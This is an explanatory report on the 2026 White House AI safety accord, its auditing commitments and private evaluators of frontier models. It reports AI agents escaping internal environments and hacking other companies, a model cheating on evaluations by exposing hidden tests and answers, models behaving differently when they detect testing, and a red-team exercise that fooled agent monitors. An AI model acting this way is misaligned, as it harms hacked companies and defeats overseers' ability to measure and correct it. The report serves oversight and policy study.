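On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The short document commits each company to four layers of checks on its own work, including an assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator. The June order had given private evaluators no role. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

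### The signers and the background

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. In December the White House listed SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI. No company had joined or left, because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

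Five of the six signatories had also made the voluntary commitments of 2023, four in July and Nvidia in a second round that September. Amazon and Microsoft made those commitments too but did not sign the accord, even though Microsoft had agreed in May to let the federal center test its models. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements.

Earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes that hack as the start of the latest push for safety.

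Some of the companies had also called for slower development of the most advanced models, but the accord includes no slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The four commitments

The accord's signers start from the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

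The first commitment is to internal controls. During training and after deployment, each company must monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as the developer wants. The signers name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. They also promise to keep their models from hacking into computer systems, which happened at Hugging Face.

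A control could be a filter that blocks questions about making a biological weapon, or an alarm that goes off when an agent connects to the internet during a test that should be offline. At least one signer was already adding such controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from 18 August, describes work to secure the company's research environments and monitor chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work.

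Second, each company must give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The team might send the biology filter a few hundred disguised questions and count how many get through. It needs authority because a warning does little good if managers can ignore it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack.

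The third commitment requires each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between quite different kinds of firm for this audit. An accounting or security firm may be good at checking records and procedures but unable to tell whether a model is hiding a capability. A group that specializes in testing models may be less able to check records and procedures.

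The last commitment is to have an independent board committee. It receives reports from the outside auditor, the internal team and the staff who run the controls, and it makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. At SpaceX, this committee would presumably answer for a company that also launches rockets and runs satellites, so its members may not know much about AI.

The accord's design closely resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Finance staff follow procedures for approving payments, internal auditors check the procedures, an outside firm examines the results, and an audit committee of the board receives the reports. American law also regulates who may audit a listed company and requires the company to publish the auditor's opinion, but the accord includes neither rule.

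### "Operating as intended"

The most important words in the accord may be "operating as intended", because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its biology filter to catch 60 percent of dangerous questions, and the auditor finds that it catches 62 percent. The auditor can truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended, even though more than a third of the dangerous questions still get through.

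Auditors of financial controls deal with this by asking both whether a control is good enough if it works as designed and whether it does work as designed. The accord clearly covers only the second question. An auditor could still comment on a weak design, and a conscientious one probably would, but a company could reply that nobody had hired the auditor for that.

Each company therefore sets most of the criteria for its own audit. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria, though these would still come from the companies under audit. The signers could have adopted existing criteria or promised to use the ones NIST is developing with its consortium, but they did neither.

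The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. After a bad result, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the company does not have to delay a model, tell its customers or inform the government.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the accord. In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

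During Trump's first term, Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies. That experience makes him a less strange choice than his current job title suggests, but his present office coordinates the intelligence agencies and gives him no power to regulate AI developers or their auditors.

According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the Force would consult AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups. The list omits auditors and evaluators, although the third commitment depends on them.

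### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates. The Force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting that the White House made public on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing. Clayton chairs the Force, and its three vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting, as did Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what each company promised:

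| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team that monitors how safe its models are |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene its independent board committee, which will check compliance |

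The commitments do not name an auditor for any of the six companies. They also do not specify whether several companies may share one. Sharing an auditor would make the companies' results easier to compare, but the auditor would depend heavily on a few clients.

A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. This could be harmless, since the auditor can spend January learning how the company works. But a company with unfinished standards in December may well want the auditor's help writing them, and an auditor that agrees will later be judging its own work.

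The board committee comes last in the timetable, and the companies only "aim" to hold its first meeting. At a listed American company, the board's audit committee appoints the outside auditor, partly so that managers cannot pick a lenient one. Under the December timetable, an AI company's managers could choose the auditor before the committee has met. The committee's first review of compliance will also probably rely on what managers and the internal team tell it, because an auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to have finished much by the end of January.

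The internal team's job also changed slightly between September and December, from checking that the controls were working to monitoring model safety. The new task sounds more like running a control than checking one, though this may just be loose drafting. If the team does end up doing the monitoring itself, nobody inside the company will be checking its work, and the outside auditor will matter even more.

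### A hypothetical audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays a security firm to help write the controls for its new model. The controls include an alarm that detects agents trying to break into other systems and a filter for questions about biological and chemical weapons. The developer then hires the same firm as its external auditor and limits the audit to cybersecurity. The firm tests the alarm, finds that it works, and delivers a clean report. The developer tells its customers that an independent auditor has checked its safety controls.

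It is unclear whether this satisfies the accord. The firm is certainly external, since the developer does not own it or employ its staff.

Whether the firm is independent depends on the meaning of the word, which the signers did not define. The firm passes the ISO/IEC glossary's narrow test if the developer does not control it, but fails the wider one because of its financial ties. The developer paid the firm to write the controls, and in a bad report the firm would be admitting that it had written them badly. American law forbids a very similar arrangement in audits of listed companies, where an auditor may not design a client's financial information systems.

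An audit limited to cybersecurity may also be too narrow. The third commitment covers "the controls, monitoring, and detection", which most naturally means all the controls described in the first commitment, including those for biological and chemical threats. A lawyer for the developer could argue otherwise, because in Webindia123's account the internal team must check "all of the controls", but the commitment on outside auditors does not include the word "all". The developer could also promise to have someone examine the biology filter later, since there is no deadline.

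The clean report does not violate the accord, which has no rules on what a report should contain. The board committee would receive the report and might catch the problem. A careful director could ask why it does not mention biology, or who wrote the controls. If the committee then sent the firm back to examine the filter, or hired a different firm, the fourth layer would have corrected a failure in the third. But the signers did not define independence for directors either, and they did not adopt the rules that stock exchanges have on this for listed companies.

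On a fair reading, the developer has probably fallen short of the third commitment twice, in its choice of firm and in the scope, though on a lenient reading it has complied. Neither the accord nor the December list includes a way to decide between these readings. The December deadline is even easier to meet, because its wording, as Stan gives it, requires only an "external" auditor, not an "independent" one.

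The report in this case would still have some value to the developer, because the firm knows the system well and, if its tests were honest, has shown that an important alarm works. But the report would do harm if a hospital or bank read "independent auditor" and "safety controls" in a sales brochure and assumed that someone without a stake in the result had checked the whole system.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, describes a similar case in which a firm reviews controls it helped design. Desai also warns that customers may read a narrow finding as a general endorsement.

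### What the accord lacks

Desai mainly criticizes the signers for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the White House or the companies adopted the rules Desai wants, particularly any preference for accredited firms. But the accord does lack these definitions, as readers can confirm from its text.

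Desai proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships with a client before they start and submit to independent quality reviews. They would also report what they examined, what they left out and what they found. Most of this would cost very little. The developer in the hypothetical case would have needed only two extra sentences in its announcement to disclose that the auditor had helped write the controls and had looked only at cybersecurity. Desai also warns that a very expensive process would shut out smaller developers, although for now the accord applies to six companies that can easily afford an audit.

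If an auditor finds a serious security flaw and the company disputes it, the auditor can report to the board committee. But the accord does not stop managers from narrowing the scope of the next audit or replacing the auditor. An auditor that hopes for work from the other five signers would also have to consider the risk of being seen as difficult. How evaluators handle such pressures depends a good deal on their contracts.

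There is also no penalty for breaking the accord, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball. Companies still face some pressure to comply, because Bessent's department and Kratsios's office have both been involved in the government's reviews of new models. A company that ignored the accord would annoy officials who may influence when it can launch its next model. This might get a company to hire an auditor by New Year, but it is a poor way to ensure a good audit unless the Force has people who can judge audits.

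The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that deceive the public. It has treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it might do the same with a developer's false claim to have passed an independent audit. But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would go after misuse of AI, which were the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

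The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit either. A developer could meet the hiring deadline by hiring a firm on 31 December and still have no findings a year later, even if it had released several new models by then. An audit of controls stays useful for longer than a test of one model because the same controls may cover several models, though controls also change.

Finally, the companies have not promised to publish the results, which makes the accord weaker in this respect than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on significant new models. The signers wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but a report that only a company's directors have read can't give the public much confidence. Publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a general conclusion would rarely help an attacker.

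Even the December deadlines will be hard for outsiders to check, because only one of the five promises, the roadmap, involves an announcement. Unless the companies or the White House volunteer more information, the public may not find out whether all six companies have hired an auditor, let alone whom they hired.

### Whether lawsuits could do the work instead

Some critics reject the whole approach. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

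Liability is already a concern for the companies. Two groups of lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack, under a state law against computer intrusion. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

The threat of lawsuits could strengthen or weaken the audits. A company that expects to be sued has a good reason to want a thorough audit, which would help it find its weaknesses early. But an audit report could become evidence that the company knew about a flaw and did nothing, so its lawyers might advise it to keep the scope narrow and the findings vague. A law could reduce this temptation by giving companies some protection for problems they find and fix quickly. The accord cannot offer that protection because it is voluntary.

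### The defense of a voluntary accord

The signers present the accord as a beginning. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg told reporters. The signers also accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Amodei was more guarded and said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Calling the accord a first step is a reasonable defense of a document that six rivals and a president agreed on, or at least signed, at a one-day meeting. The defense is less persuasive because the Biden White House also called its 2023 commitments a first step, and three years later there is still no general federal law on advanced models.

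The White House also argues that cooperation works better than rules. Robles reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said he saw "tremendous self-policing" and thought outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He is partly right about that difficulty, but it also counts against the accord, because models too complex for a government inspector may also be too complex for a private auditor, who would have fewer powers and probably less time. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety and that the developers were "moving together as one". The companies do share an interest in avoiding another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they also compete to release models first, and an audit that delays a launch would bring these two interests into conflict.

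The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, gives the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing advanced AI remain open.

Perhaps the best argument for the accord is that the likely alternative was nothing. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, described consensus in Congress as "elusive". He also said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. State legislatures have been active, but Duball writes that they have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. Even a vague promise by six leading companies to let an outsider examine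 their controls is therefore progress. Unlike the earlier federal measures, the accord also creates a group of large customers that must hire a private auditor by a set date.

But being better than nothing is a low standard. Without an act of Congress, the companies could have used the same voluntary document to define independence, set a date for the first reports and promise to publish a summary. They can still do so, most obviously in the roadmaps due on 31 December.

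## Private evaluators and the terms on which they work

The six companies in the accord have until 31 December to engage outside auditors, and they can choose from three kinds. Non-profit research groups test advanced models and sometimes study how developers control them. Specialist testing companies attack models and products for clients. Accounting and security-certification firms check whether a company's controls meet a published standard. The research groups are much smaller than the accounting firms but have done far more work on dangerous capabilities.

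### Three kinds of evaluator

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It measures what agents can do, and researches whether they might take actions nobody intended and whether anyone would notice. Nearly all its income comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

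METR publishes more than most evaluators. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluation reports, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three alone, all on Chinese models. METR also reviews developers' own risk reports.

Other research groups specialize more narrowly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on evaluations that look inside a model.

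Specialist testing companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs look for ways around a model's safeguards. Ordinary penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, can check how well a developer protects its servers. Clients usually pay for this work, and the public sees little of it. Contracts often restrict what an evaluator may disclose, and developers' reports on new models sometimes mention outside testers without naming them.

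Accounting and certification firms also depend on client fees for income. Schellman, whose chief executive criticized the accord's vague terms, is one of the 50 largest American accounting firms that offer technology compliance services. Sensiba, another accounting firm, offers certification under two international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management. The market for AI certificates is young. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited its first ISO 42001 certifier in September 2024.

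An ISO 42001 auditor might check that a company has put someone in charge of AI risks and keeps records of its decisions. The standard covers management, so a certificate is weak evidence about what any particular model will do. The public usually learns only that the company passed.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

The accounting firms' main product for technology companies is the SOC 2 examination, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It covers a company's general controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An auditor might check that former employees can no longer log in.

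AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), addresses AI agents, which SOC 2 was not designed to do. AIUC developed it with partners including the law firm Orrick and the security organization MITRE. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. For example, testers might try to talk a shop's customer-service agent into paying an improper refund. AIUC updates the standard quarterly.

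The AICPA and AIUC have an offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. This suits business customers, who need to know both that an agent behaves well and that its supplier keeps data safe. Many suppliers already buy SOC 2 reports, so it is easier to sell them AIUC-1 as an addition than to persuade them to hire an unfamiliar evaluator.

Some accounting firms are also customers. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to give it hidden instructions.

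AIUC owns the standard, accredits the auditors, and sells both certification and insurance, which is an unusual number of roles for one organization. OSHA's program for electrical equipment divides most of this work among separate bodies. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it could lose money if it certified and insured a bad agent, but this incentive mainly applies to losses its policies cover. Brundage and his co-authors, who include two people from AIUC, think insurance is most useful for operational risks in deployed systems and less useful for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

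AIUC-1 is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital buying an agent to book appointments. It is a poor fit for the accord because a certificate for one of OpenAI's agents would provide little evidence of how the company controls a stronger model that only its own staff can use.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of frontier testing because METR disclosed many of the terms on which it worked. METR (2026) published its summary on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners.

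METR worked with OpenAI under what it called a standard nondisclosure agreement. It takes no payment for evaluations.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version through an API, which let METR send requests to the models without receiving copies of them. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex coding software and updated its answers to key questions from an earlier METR questionnaire.

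METR did not disclose how much time it had. For comparison, in 2025 it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

METR ran its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a set of software tasks. METR knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person, and it uses the model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

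**Results.** The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
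|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

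METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside test is less independent than it looks when its own measurement fails and the evaluator then relies on the developer's numbers.

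OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had disclosed the same arrangement in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

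Besides the time horizon, METR could not determine whether a later model that misbehaved less would be better behaved or would have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot distinguish these possibilities, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

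That warning is unusually candid, and it applies to most frontier evaluations.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much an auditor saw and what the auditor had to take on trust. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
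|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and a few internal records | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, extensive records, and interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
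| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year, with some investment in protecting trade secrets. They were unsure about the top two levels, which they hoped might be ready in 2027. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could, for example, let the United States and China verify each other's promises about AI.

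The levels also guard against an "abstraction error", a conclusion about a whole company drawn from one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot has excellent filters while the developer's engineers use a more capable model with none. At AAL-1, the auditor might never learn of that model.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 fairly well, and the larger project behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to AAL-2. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and METR assessed what agents could do inside those companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the finding that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have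 hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR could not have reached that conclusion by testing one public model, though its assessment window lasted only a month.

The accord does not specify a level, so a company could meet the December deadline with an engagement well below AAL-1, and the public would have no label showing this.

### When the company chooses and pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please the client.

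Under some accounting rules, a client is considered a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's annual fees. The frontier market is too small for that rule to work easily. An auditor that served only the six accord companies and charged them equally would get about 17 percent of its income from each, which is over the limit. A big accounting firm would easily stay under it because AI clients would be a tiny share of its business. Strict revenue limits could therefore steer the work toward the firms with the least experience of frontier models.

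Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict, because METR, like the federal center, still depends on developers' goodwill for access. There is some evidence that it can criticize them anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic kept cooperating, and METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. But this evidence comes from only one company, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety.

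The easiest remedy is disclosure. Eight organizations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the findings. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. Disclosures such as METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol let a careful reader give a report less weight, but they don't change the evaluator's incentives.

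Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from becoming too familiar with the companies they evaluate. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years. The case for a similar rule in AI became stronger in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, who called that setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticize them.

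Rotating evaluators is difficult because qualified replacements are scarce, and a new evaluator may take months to understand a developer's systems. The same shortage makes it hard to require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Brundage and his co-authors suggest letting recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties.

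Pooled funding would go further. Companies could pay a levy into a fund run by an independent body or a regulator, or insurers and large customers could pay for audits instead. At the paper's lowest price, AAL-2 audits of all six accord companies would cost about $6 million in total, which the companies could easily afford. Who spent the money would matter a good deal, because lenient auditors would keep their advantage if companies paid into a pool but each still picked its own auditor. The paper does not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

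Donations can protect an evaluator's findings, but they can also narrow the questions it studies. A donor who worries about rogue AI, for example, may pay for studies of that risk but not for studies of medical errors.

Researchers also need legal protection. A tester who tries to get dangerous answers from a chatbot may break the developer's terms of service and lose the account. An auditor whose honest report lowers a client's share price may face a lawsuit it can't afford to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a "safe harbor" to protect testers who act in good faith, report flaws responsibly and follow recognized practices, but warns against making it so broad that neither developer nor auditor is liable when something goes wrong. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising in writing not to retaliate.

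### Too few people

Nobody has an exact count of the organizations able to do frontier work. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "a handful" of specialized nonprofits and government institutes with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff in total. At the end of 2025, METR had between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, so a large part of the world's capacity was in government institutes, and much of that was outside the United States.

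Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role without one. Few evaluators could meet that standard alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes instead that a lead auditor hire specialists, so that an accounting firm might examine a company's records while a research group tested the models. It also suggests training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. According to the paper, the field could probably cover the industry this way at the lower assurance levels, but not at the highest.

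Money is becoming less of a constraint for METR, the best-known evaluator, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the paper's lowest price, far more than METR has the staff to perform, though it also plans to spend some of the money on research. A smaller evaluator without METR's reputation would probably find fundraising much harder.

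### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it does in ordinary use. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to the apparent identity of the user. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user identity given to the model. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer users presented as AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning.

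Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. This is no longer visible in newer models. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Steinhardt said.

Apollo Research also found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated it was undergoing an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The new model may be worse at recognizing tests, or it may recognize them just as often without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasts this finding with METR's view that OpenAI's reports of open misbehavior were a good sign, because a company that catches cheating would probably catch worse things too. Both views are reasonable, but METR's argument is stronger for misbehavior that a model doesn't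 try to hide, and METR itself saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it does not expect to be watched. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have begun.

Evaluators can partly avoid the difficulty by testing the company's defenses instead of the model. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the software that monitors agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. In October METR published an account of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that found new vulnerabilities.

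This method works even if the model recognizes every test, because the attacker is a person. It is also close to what the accord calls for auditors to check. But it requires a skilled attacker and a company willing to give that person access, and it tests the monitors against human ingenuity, which may differ from a future model's.

### Access and secrecy

Evaluators mostly want the same things: more time, versions of a model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, enough computing power, freedom to publish, and the chance to talk to staff. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving access to nothing. For the higher assurance levels, auditors would need to examine a model's weights and internal workings, which most auditors never see.

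Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving private evaluators access to their models. Anyone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without safeguards, and a careless evaluator could give a competitor months of warning about a new product. An evaluator that works for several rivals might also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

METR (2026) describes how it tries to protect confidential information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its answers. New staff practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type 1 certification.

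METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but the incidents support the developers' view that every outside evaluator is another place where secrets could leak.

Secrecy also limits what evaluators tell the public. METR instructs its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies and to avoid sweeping comparisons between them. An evaluator may therefore not tell a policymaker which developer is the most careless, even if the evaluator is one of the few people who know.

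Better technology could ease the conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried OpenMined's software, the subject of the federal center's research agreement, on protected hardware, but so far only with small systems that are not in commercial use. Companies can already use older methods, such as letting auditors read documents on company premises or on computers the company monitors.

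Amodei proposes giving evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and letting them publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that begins by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since an unredacted report on a security flaw could help an attacker. Edwards's doubt is harder to answer. She expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, and an outsider cannot tell why the company removed a paragraph.

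METR's risk report on the four companies had better terms than its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report. It said the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. An auditor under the accord could publish the same kind of statement without revealing secrets. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they wouldn't have to guess whether the company had cut the most important findings.

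## Proposals for a body to supervise private evaluators

Under the accord, an outside auditor answers only to the company that hires it. Several American proposals would keep private evaluators but have another body supervise them. Some would have an industry body set standards and certify auditors, while others would have a government office license evaluators, with the power to revoke those licenses. None of the federal proposals had taken effect by early December 2026.

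### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis called for an American body to test the most capable models. He runs Google DeepMind, so the body would supervise his own company.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. The developer would share that model with the body up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the June order. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

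Industry would provide most of the body's funding, because it would need a lot of computing power and would compete with AI companies for staff. The body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

Hassabis gives private evaluators a supporting role, suggesting that the body could "promote an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with assessments and write new tests. He does not specify who would hire these auditors. If the body did, a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one, which would improve on the accord. Developers would also advise on the first tests until the body could write its own and keep them secret.

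Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports support for the idea from leaders of companies it would regulate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

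### The FINRA model

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for insider trading and resolves disputes. FINRA's members fund this work through fees.

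FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public must generally join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks its rules. Expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and firms can appeal penalties to the SEC. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so a full copy of FINRA would need an act of Congress.

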